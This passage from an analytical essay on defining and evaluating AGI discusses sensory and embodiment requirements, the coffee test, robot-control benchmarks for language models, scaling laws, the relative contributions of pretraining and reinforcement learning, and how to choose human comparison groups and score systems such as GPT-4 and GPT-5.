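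If an evaluator gives a text-only system zero for sight and hearing, the system's perception score will probably fall below the human median, which Burnell and colleagues would consider a significant weakness. If the evaluator skips the senses the system lacks, the same system could do well. The evaluator should decide which rule to use before testing and report it with the score.

### What blind and deaf people show

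Blind people and deaf people are generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require sight or hearing. Yet neither group could score the full 100 points on the Hendrycks list. A blind adult would lose 10 points for visual processing, 4 for visual working memory and 1 for the dual n-back, leaving at most 85. A deaf adult who doesn't speak would lose 10 for auditory processing, 2 for auditory working memory and 1 for the dual n-back, leaving at most 87.

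Someone who is both deaf and blind could lose the same 28 points as a text-only system. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two, graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and wrote a dozen books. She learned to speak, so she might have earned a point or two for her voice, but would still have scored far below 100. Yet she was a well-educated adult, the standard Hendrycks and colleagues chose.

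This argument doesn't show that a system can do without senses altogether. Keller learned language through touch, when her teacher spelled words into her hand, and she could smell, move about and handle objects. A text-only system can do none of this. Intelligence might require at least one sense even if it doesn't require any particular one, just as a person can live without either kidney but not without both.

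The best defence of the Hendrycks list is that a definition can describe the range of things people do without claiming that each is essential to intelligence. A hospital with no maternity ward may have excellent doctors, but it doesn't offer everything people expect of a general hospital. Similarly, a text-only system might reason brilliantly and still be unable to check an X-ray or notice that a caller is crying. On this reading, the score of 72 measures how much of the human range the system covers, so it would be a mistake to call the system 72 per cent as intelligent as a person.

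This reply works for most of the list, but Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim. They include image generation because they consider turning abstract ideas into pictures "a critical component of general intelligence in the modern era". Many blind people can't do this, yet they clearly have general intelligence.

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) similarly argues that understanding human intelligence requires considering the body, but that a general notion of intelligence should also cover agents with different bodies or none. A judge could accept both points by counting a text-only system as generally intelligent within the tasks that text allows, while denying that it can match the full range of a typical adult's abilities.

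### Does AGI need a body?

Morris and colleagues restrict AGI to cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. They say physical skills make a system more general but are not required. They also observe that AI's physical abilities seemed to lag behind its other abilities in 2023. This lag would be a poor reason to leave physical skills out, because a definition shouldn't depend on what engineers currently find hard.

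Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition limited to cognitive tasks seems to leave out walking, and so isn't general. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for computers than the movements any toddler can make. Walking feels easy to us because of evolution, but controlling a body takes a great deal of computation. They are right that a non-physical task isn't necessarily difficult. But people with severe paralysis can be as intelligent as anyone else, so the argument from blind and deaf people applies here too.

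Others argue that a system needs a body to become intelligent. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls embodiment the foundation of goal-directed behaviour and says that an embodied AI necessarily has agency. Even if every embodied AI has agency, that doesn't show that agency requires a body. A program that books flights or repairs software pursues goals without one.

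A more plausible argument is that some knowledge of the world is hard to get from text. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that text conveys tacit knowledge poorly, such as how hard to grip an egg, and that text combined with other kinds of data conveys more of it. It argues that a system could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. It also argues that a system could be intelligent with no knowledge of the physical world.

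A definition of AGI can require knowledge of the world without specifying how systems must learn it. If handling objects turns out to be the only way to learn how they behave, systems that have never handled any will fail test questions about spilt milk and toppling chairs. The definition therefore doesn't need to mention bodies.

### The coffee test and Physical AGI

In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a body. A machine must enter a kitchen it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It has to find the coffee, the water and a mug, work out how the coffee maker operates, and use it without breaking anything. Assembly Magazine reports that Wozniak also invited inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup, and that he suggested this as a goal for a 15-year-old.

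Goldfeder and colleagues like the test because it shows how well people adapt to unfamiliar places, and it reminds them that language alone isn't enough. The AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed a harder version, in which the system has to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. This was one of five tasks, and most of the others, such as understanding a novel, need no body. Morris and colleagues say that failing some of these tasks may show that a system isn't AGI, but passing them all may not show that it is.

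The coffee test is good at exposing systems that work only in familiar surroundings. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the machine might lack the knowledge to make coffee, or it might have the knowledge and lack the dexterity.

Some researchers make acting in the physical world part of the goal. *Physical AI*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in October 2026, defines its subject as systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback". The field is working towards a general form of these systems, called physical AGI. A system that only answers questions would not qualify, however good its answers were. But the body need not look like a person's. The monograph also covers factories, public infrastructure and automated laboratories, so Gubrud's machine for running a factory would easily fit.

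*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels for robots and requires more senses than either of the ten-part lists. From the third level up, a robot needs abilities beyond vision and language, including hearing, touch and a sense of heat. The paper suggests that at the top two levels these senses also help a robot learn physical laws, which might allow it to generalise.

### Does skill in text predict skill elsewhere?

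If models that did well on text tests also reliably had good sight and motor control, it would matter less which of these abilities a definition required. Recent results suggest that general-purpose models transfer more of their ability to controlling robots than many people expected, but unevenly. All the models below can process images, so the results are only weak evidence about text-only systems.

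GPT-6 Astra was not built specifically for robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Its fifth attempt was very good. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November 2026, language models held the top two places on an index of robot-control programs, ahead of every program designed to control robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best program completed at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months, after rising from 17 to 25 per cent over the previous year. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, adds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

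The most detailed results come from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Full success earned 100 points and partial progress earned fewer.

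| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked to its goal in every attempt. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine, a task most adults would find easier than playing the melody.

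The ranking also depends on the kind of test. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness, but Astra led by 13.5 points with the humanoid.

An October 2026 contest called RoboColiseum showed a similar split between understanding and handling. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, says that four general-purpose models controlled simulated robots through the same software. They beat a specialist robot program at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to it at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The robot could evidently make the movement, so the model's failure was in working out where to grip.

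In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use, and they measured safe conduct rather than general ability. Even so, a judge who had seen only the written answers would have badly overestimated how well these models handle physical surroundings.

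No published result here amounts to passing the coffee test. One of Artificial Analysis' tasks covers a single step, in which the robot has to pour at least 150 millilitres of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5 per cent. The robot maker Figure, run by Adcock (2026), came closer to Wozniak's conditions in September, when it rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid do tasks in them without any new training. But Figure ran this trial itself, and the evidence would be stronger if an outside evaluator had chosen the homes and tasks.

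A judge who uses the coffee test should run it in three ways. In the first run, the system controls a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the second, a person controls the same robot through the same camera. If the person fails too, the robot may be the problem. In the third, the system watches through a camera and instructs a person, who follows the instructions literally and offers no help. A system that succeeds only as an instructor knows how to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen but can't control a body well enough to do it. That failure would rule out Physical AGI, but it would not count against the system under a definition limited to cognitive tasks.

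## Deciding whether self-supervised scaling belongs in a definition

Unlike continual learning, transfer and multimodality, self-supervised scaling is a training method rather than an ability. If a definition of AGI required it, whether a system counts as AGI would depend on how it was trained as well as what it can do. Whether that is sensible depends on what the method does and what people claim about it.

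### How a model learns by prediction

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She filled the kettle to make some tea." The model receives everything up to "some" and gives each possible next word a probability. (In practice it predicts tokens, which are often fragments of words.) Say it gives "tea" 0.5, "coffee" 0.25 and everything else 0.25 between them. The loss measures how badly it did:

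loss = −log₂(probability given to the word that came next)

The next word was "tea", so the loss is −log₂(0.5), or 1. If it had been "coffee", the loss would have been 2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If training on many similar sentences raises the probability of "tea" to 0.8, the loss on this sentence falls to 0.32.

Developers average the loss over a lot of text. They also measure it on held-out text, which the model has not trained on, to check that it has learned more than the sentences in its training data.

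The method works without words. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next token in records of human chess games. Each move took four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a marker for special cases such as check. The vocabulary had 81 tokens.

For images, a developer can hide patches of a photograph and have the model fill them in. The loss might be the average squared difference between the guessed and true brightness of each pixel. If a hidden pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the model guesses 0.6, the squared error is 0.04. For video, the model can predict later frames from earlier ones.

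Goldfeder and colleagues argue that predicting pixels is the wrong target because the physical world is too detailed and too random. In a video of a car approaching a cyclist beside a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels has to predict where every leaf will be, although no leaf affects whether the car hits the cyclist. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer latent prediction, in which the model compresses what it sees into a representation and predicts the representation of the missing part. It can then ignore the leaves and keep track of the car. However, a model that chooses its own representation could give every input the same one and predict it perfectly, so designers have to add something that prevents this.

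### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how the loss will fall as a developer scales up. The best-known one comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from their model, Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss on held-out text.
- N is the number of weights in the model.
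- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Even a perfect reader can't be sure whether the woman with the kettle wants tea or coffee.
- A, B, α and β are positive constants that researchers estimate from the training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Doubling the model's size therefore cuts A/N^α by about a fifth (2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79), and doubling the data cuts B/D^β by slightly less. Neither changes E. The computation needed is roughly 6 × N × D, so doubling both N and D quadruples it, and each further doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

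Scaling laws are useful for planning. Magic, which is trying to build coding agents, fitted one to its own training runs in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) and used it to project what larger runs would achieve.

But the law predicts loss, and its formula has no term for intelligence. Shen and colleagues fitted a law of the same form to their chess models. The loss of one of those models could get arbitrarily close to E and the model would still be limited to chess, so following a scaling law can't show that a model is generally intelligent.

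Even the link between training computation and test scores is loose. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the further training that follows the main round of prediction (pretraining). Before post-training, models trained with more computation often scored lower than models from other families trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with computation. The study also found that only one underlying dimension of performance clearly rose with pretraining computation. If that is right, more computation will not raise a system's scores equally on all ten headings of a capability list.

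### Three claims about scaling

People who say that scaling leads to AGI may mean that scaling is sufficient, so a large enough model trained on enough data will be an AGI. They may mean only that it is a promising or necessary route, and that other ingredients are needed too. Or they may mean that scaling is part of the definition, so a system trained in some other way wouldn't be AGI whatever it could do.

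In the strongest version of the claim that scaling is sufficient, as Kriuk describes it, the structure of general intelligence is already present in the statistical patterns of large and varied data, and a big enough model will extract it. Kriuk says that much of the research community and nearly all of the industry believe more scale will close the gap, but he disagrees. One of his reasons is that people still have to select the data, design the rewards and tune the model for safety, and that this work has grown along with the models. The amount of help developers have to give a model doesn't show that the finished model lacks general ability.

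Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, also deny that scaling is sufficient. They argue that language models lack persistent memory, causal reasoning and goal-directed behaviour because of their design, so making them bigger brings diminishing returns. Their claim about memory still holds for models with frozen weights, but their claim about goals has not held up, because the systems of 2026 can pursue a goal through an unfamiliar game or a long software task. However, developers used more than self-supervised learning to give systems this ability.

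More narrowly, Magic believes that pretraining, reinforcement learning for agents and long context are together enough to build superhuman coding agents and automate AI research. Of these, only pretraining is self-supervised.

Many researchers consider self-supervised learning a promising route to AGI. In *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2021) pretrained a model on loosely related multimodal data from the internet and called the result a "transformative stride towards AGI". However, they defined AGI as mimicking the core cognitive activities of humans, without reference to self-supervised learning. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend self-supervised learning. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both their paper and *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, which is consistent because a route can be promising without being sufficient.

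None of the ten lists compared earlier firmly supports the third claim. Voss and Jovanović come closest, but they mention self-supervision only as one way for a system to learn without a human in the loop. A judge can turn this into a required ability by asking whether the system can learn from unlabelled experience. A system could pass that test regardless of how its developer trained it.

### Is language enough?

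Blaise Agüera y Arcas gives the best argument that text prediction alone could produce general intelligence. As Musser reports, he accepts that a language model, like a chess engine, trains on one task, but he thinks this task is special because of the knowledge it requires. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete". In computer science, a problem is "complete" for a class if a method for solving it can be adapted to solve every other problem in the class. If he is right, a system that masters language could be adapted to every other task that requires general intelligence.

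Musser points out that this isn't true of people. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separated. In any case, these patients show that a person can reason without language. Someone who spoke fluently about everything but couldn't reason would be a better counterexample to the idea that mastering language brings reasoning with it.

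His argument does explain why language models are so broad. A user can describe almost any task in words and the model can attempt it, whereas a chess engine can only play chess. But the model may not be able to do what the user describes. In the humanoid robot tests, no model got any laundry into the washing machine, although the task is easy to describe.

Musser adds that language models can now call other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses, so language gives them access to still more abilities. This supports the claim that a system built around a language model could be general. It gives weaker support to the claim that self-supervised scaling is sufficient, because the calculator or search engine that the model calls did not come from predicting text.

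### Learning quickly, and learning from less

Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning because their goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, depends on fast adaptation. They argue that a system needs generic knowledge to specialise quickly in many tasks. Teaching it with labelled examples is often impractical, because large and reliable sets of labels are rare outside research benchmarks, whereas self-supervised learning can use any data with some internal structure. They add, citing several studies of image recognition, that self-supervised learning has matched or beaten learning from labels even where labels were plentiful.

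They also want the system to have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop. A system that can simulate the results of its actions can plan, and may manage a new task with few or no examples. For example, a robot with a good world model could work out that a sofa won't fit up the stairs before trying to carry it.

Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors and a pioneer of neural networks, has long doubted that predicting one token after another can do this. The paper says that the errors of such models grow exponentially with the length of the prediction, and cites a lecture in which he put the argument as a formula:

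P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the chance of a mistake at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and one of 500 tokens has less than a 1 per cent chance. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs them. But models that check their work can repair mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it compared its predictions with the screen in a maze game. The formula is therefore a reason to want error correction, but only a weak reason to think that token prediction can't lead to AGI.

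Even if this argument is right, it supports self-supervised learning only as a means of adapting quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues explicitly leave the architecture open.

Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's models learn far too inefficiently to count as truly intelligent. He told Musser that such a system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet, or use vast computing power for a simple query. He expects it to be more compact than a human and to have "read far less than us".

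The gap he describes is real. Someone who read 50,000 words a day for 40 years would read 730 million words. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, used a collection of web pages with about 9 billion tokens as its standard training set for 2019. That is roughly nine times as many words, and the set is tiny by current standards.

But no human could fully meet Bach's standard, because part of it is having read far less than people have. It suits a definition of superintelligence better than one of AGI. The more modest requirement that a general system learn about as efficiently as a person is fair for new tasks, where an evaluator can measure the practice. It is harder to justify as a limit on what the system read before the test. An adult who had read the whole internet would not be less intelligent for it, although they would get less credit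 for each new skill under Chollet's formula.

Efficiency can also improve while the method stays the same. Magic reports that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. That amount is around half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020. The reported improvement is in computation rather than the amount of text, so it addresses only part of Bach's complaint.

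### Two systems that behave alike

Morris and colleagues base their principle of "capabilities, not processes" on a point from Alan Turing. They say that whether a machine can think is an interesting question, but separate from what it can do, which is easier to measure and matters more for judging the machine's effects. The principle also keeps researchers from mistaking an interesting feature of one design for a requirement for every AGI.

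If the definition includes the training method, it could classify two systems with the same abilities differently. Suppose a hospital can choose between two systems to handle its correspondence, rotas and budgets. One learned by predicting trillions of words, and the other learned by trial and error in simulated workplaces, with a reward for each job done well. On every task, old or new, they give the same answers and make the same mistakes. They also learn new procedures at the same speed and remember them for the same time.

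A definition that required self-supervised scaling would call one of these systems AGI but not the other, even though the hospital could swap them without any patient noticing. They would replace the same workers and pose the same dangers if someone misused them. The distinction is therefore of no use to anyone who wants "AGI" to mark a goal, a forecast or a risk. People might care how a developer trained a system because of energy use or copyright, but neither bears on whether the system is intelligent.

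Real systems come close to this case. DeepMind's AlphaGo started learning Go by imitating human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. It would be odd to say that AlphaZero couldn't really play Go because it skipped the imitation.

The same test applies to Kriuk's own term, Artificial Adaptive Intelligence, his proposed stage between narrow AI and AGI. A system has it to the extent that it performs well on diverse tasks without any "human-specified tunable hyperparameters", settings such as the learning rate that a developer picks by hand. Two systems could behave identically and differ only in whether a person or a program had picked the learning rate. Counting hand-picked settings would therefore be a poor way to decide which system is more intelligent, though it may be a good way to track how much work developers have to do.

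The best objection to the capabilities principle is that nobody can test every behaviour. Two systems may get the same scores on a thousand tests and differ on the next one, and the only warning may be a difference in how they were trained. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one, can be such a warning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) observes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A judge who knows that a model is distilled should therefore test it on material unlike the benchmarks before trusting its scores.

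That makes training history useful evidence about what a system can do, but not part of the definition. Morris and colleagues note, however, that progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may one day allow measures of process that matter to future definitions. Such measures would look at how the system works now rather than how it was trained.

### Where recent progress came from

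For several years, pretraining drove most of the progress. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling, and says OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. GPT-4.5 increased it another tenfold in February 2025. By then developers were putting more effort into reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a pretrained model for correct answers and teaches it to reason at length before answering.

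Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

OpenAI's models allow a rough comparison between more pretraining and RL with longer reasoning. According to *RL environments and RL for science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, o1 scored 143 a month later, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. GPT-4.5, which relied on much more pretraining, scored 138. More pretraining helped, but RL and longer reasoning helped more. OpenAI also used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

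Some of the gain came from computation at answer time rather than from training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He estimated how much better the new model was with answers of the same length, and how much more it gained by reasoning for longer.

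| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares come from one pair of models, and other researchers at Epoch AI had put the split at about half and half. The two sources of improvement are also hard to separate, because RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Epoch AI's reply to Ord adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of time. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* also objects that a model naturally uses more computation on a bigger job, just as a person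 would charge more for it, so higher compute use doesn't prove that the model improved only by thinking for longer.

Pretraining still matters because the later gains depend on it. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of up to a billion weights for different lengths of time, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Models with lower loss after pretraining did better after RL, and with the most RL the two rankings matched almost perfectly (an absolute correlation of 0.99). Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. For the smallest model in this comparison, the best share of computation to use for RL rose from 5 per cent with a small compute budget to 32 per cent with a large one, so pretraining still took up most of the computation. They found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics.

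On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the chess models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had given a probability below 5 per cent, though it also strengthened some wrong ones. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that a small language model that could reliably carry out every step of a solution sometimes still learned nothing from RL, because it never happened to put the steps together and so never earned a reward. A modest number of worked examples was enough for the model to start learning from RL.

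Even within pretraining, some of the gains came from better data and model designs rather than greater scale. The study on Patel's website compared small models trained with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from better ways of collecting and filtering it, though according to the study, careful filtering may matter less for large models.

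The evidence does not support the claim that self-supervised scaling is sufficient for AGI, because the models that come closest to the definitions have all had a great deal of RL and reason at length when they answer. It doesn't rule the claim out either, because nobody has trained a model a thousand times larger by prediction alone. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, so the balance between pretraining and RL may have shifted again in newer models. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, wrote in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that "pre-training isn't dead" and that scaling it would become worthwhile again once the returns from reasoning slowed down.

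Self-supervised learning seems to be a promising route, since RL has worked best on models that already predict well, but no one has proven that it is necessary. AlphaZero learned Go without it, though in Go the rules limit the possible moves and every game has a winner. Shen and colleagues think that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for language models, because an untrained model choosing among so many possible words would almost never earn a reward. This is a current engineering obstacle that someone may overcome.

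A judge should leave the training method out of the definition and use it to decide what to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no speedup, though from thin data, on a fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. If a developer has relied heavily on reinforcement learning, the judge should give extra attention to work that a computer can't easily check, such as settling a dispute between two colleagues or deciding which of three research ideas is worth a year's funding.

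## Turning test results into a verdict

After a system is tested, someone still has to decide which people to compare it with, which of its parts count, and how to combine the scores. Psychology does not settle these choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, separates CHC theory, which predates the dispute over AI, from the steps AI researchers added, which are adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying the result. Those steps could be wrong even if the theory is right.

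### Which people to compare with

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with a well-educated adult, but they publish no results from human test-takers. A system earns points by passing the tasks they set, however well anyone else does on them. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tasks as the system and calculate the percentage of those people it outperforms, so its score would depend on who was tested.

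Setting tasks takes less work, but the standard then depends on an imagined person, whose description can change. In the first release of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues described general knowledge as familiar to "most members of society". The current version uses "most well-educated people", which covers more knowledge, yet the scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 stayed the same. The tasks also suit some well-educated adults better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. For example, a doctor in Osaka might lose points on US history that a teenager in Ohio would earn.

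Burnell and colleagues propose a wide sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States) because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They exclude children and people with less schooling because real-world tasks often need knowledge that people develop by adulthood and through formal education.

Todd would set the bar higher. *Do we already have AGI?* argues that beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, because employers hire people who specialise in the job.

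The choice can reverse a verdict. In an invented example, a system scores 72 out of 100 on a planning test, and scores in each group follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Group's median | Standard deviation | System's percentile | Score needed for the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with upper secondary education | 60 | 12 | 84th | 88 |
| University graduates | 70 | 10 | 58th | 93 |
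| Professional project managers | 80 | 8 | 16th | 99 |

The system scores well above the median of the general sample, slightly above the median graduate, and well below the median project manager. It doesn't reach the 99th percentile of any group.

Todd's standard makes sense for a definition about jobs, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter. But applied to all ten abilities at once, it would describe a specialist in everything. A representative sample fits better when the definition is about the range of one person's abilities. If the evaluator publishes the full range of human scores, readers who prefer a stricter threshold can apply it themselves.

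Even the median is a hard standard when a system has to reach it on every ability, because few people would do so themselves. Burnell and colleagues say that such a system can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each ability separately, but the half it beats at reasoning may not be the half it beats at social cognition. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people above the median on all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only 1 person in 11 would pass.

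Almost nobody would reach the 99th percentile on all ten, so a threshold there is closer to a definition of superintelligence than to the ordinary human range. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test, in which the system must equal the best score in the sample on every ability, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

Uncertainty also affects comparisons with the median. Burnell and colleagues list three sources: tasks that are badly written or too similar, tests that fail to isolate the ability, and the randomness of the models, which can give very different answers to the same question. Requiring a system to beat the median on all ten abilities compounds these errors. Suppose a system is above the median on all ten, but each test has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly placing it below. If the errors are independent, the system will pass all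 ten tests only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Evaluators should therefore repeat the tests and treat scores too close to the median as undecided.

### Which parts count as the system

A reader of Todd's essay objected to any comparison with human ability, because a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues' partial answer is to give the people in the sample the same tools as the AI.

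Burnell and colleagues would test whole systems, including any built-in tools or modules, partly for practical reasons. Companies often don't disclose how their products work internally, and outsiders may be unable to separate the model from everything around it. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs.

The harness can change the score a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This drawback has been compared to handing a person a calculator, but it matters only if the score is credited to the model alone. A payroll department can establish that a clerk makes fewer mistakes with a calculator without deciding whether the clerk has become cleverer. But that result doesn't show how well the clerk would do without the calculator, just as a score obtained with a harness doesn't show how well the model would do without it.

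Evaluators should use the same configuration for every test and describe it exactly when they report the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which switches automatically between short and long reasoning, and they note that the model is often slow when it reasons at length. An evaluator who tested reasoning in the slow mode and speed in the fast one could produce an excellent profile that no single setting of the product would match.

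The description should include any help a person gives the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* criticises the Hendrycks definition for leaving open whether prompted performance is enough. If a user has to break a project into steps before the system can do it, the user has done some of the planning.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and exclude retrieval when they test memory, because they consider it a workaround. But written reasoning is open to the same objection. A model that works through a problem in text before answering uses its fluency in writing to make up for what it can't work out in one step. This also takes extra computation, which is one of their objections to long contexts. Yet they allowed written reasoning, and GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, while GPT-4, which came out before reasoning models, earned none.

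One possible defence is that written reasoning comes entirely from the model, whereas retrieval brings in outside material. That would justify banning a search engine, but not a file of the model's own notes.

A better rule is to ask whether the aid does what the test is supposed to measure. In a logic puzzle, writing out the steps is the reasoning, so there is no reason to forbid it. In a test of historical knowledge, a search engine provides the knowledge being tested. Working memory is harder to judge. In one of the Hendrycks tasks, the test-taker starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 and then reverses the order. People would normally have to do this in their heads, whereas a model that writes down each stage is in effect using written notes.

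The same aid can therefore be fair in one test and unfair in another, and Burnell and colleagues accept that evaluators will have to consider each test separately. Some of these decisions are easier because their list of abilities to measure includes using tools and generating internal thoughts.

### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models on their ten abilities. The results are now dated, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but they are the best available example of how to turn a list of abilities into a single score.

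| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Half of culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction, all of adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | All of auditory, most of visual, half of cross-modal |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
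| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | All of avoiding hallucinations, a third of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | All of reasoning and scanning, half of perception, a third of generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetic coding, rhythm, musical judgement, a third of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | All but reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

Some publications, including the AI Safety Newsletter in October 2025, give GPT-5 a total of 58. This total comes from an addition error in the first release of the paper, which listed 5 points for working memory although the parts add up to 4 (2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for vision and 1 for combining senses). The current version corrects the error, which lowers the total to 57 without any new test.

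A third of GPT-5's 30-point improvement over GPT-4 came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Weak visual processing also seems to have lowered GPT-5's scores in other categories. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. GPT-5 may therefore have lost points for induction and for vision because of the same weakness. Adding up the ten scores treats them as separate facts about a system, but some of them may overlap.

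A zero doesn't always mean that a model lacks an ability entirely, either. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, where people average 88.9 per cent. Yet its official score for visual reasoning was 0 out of 2.

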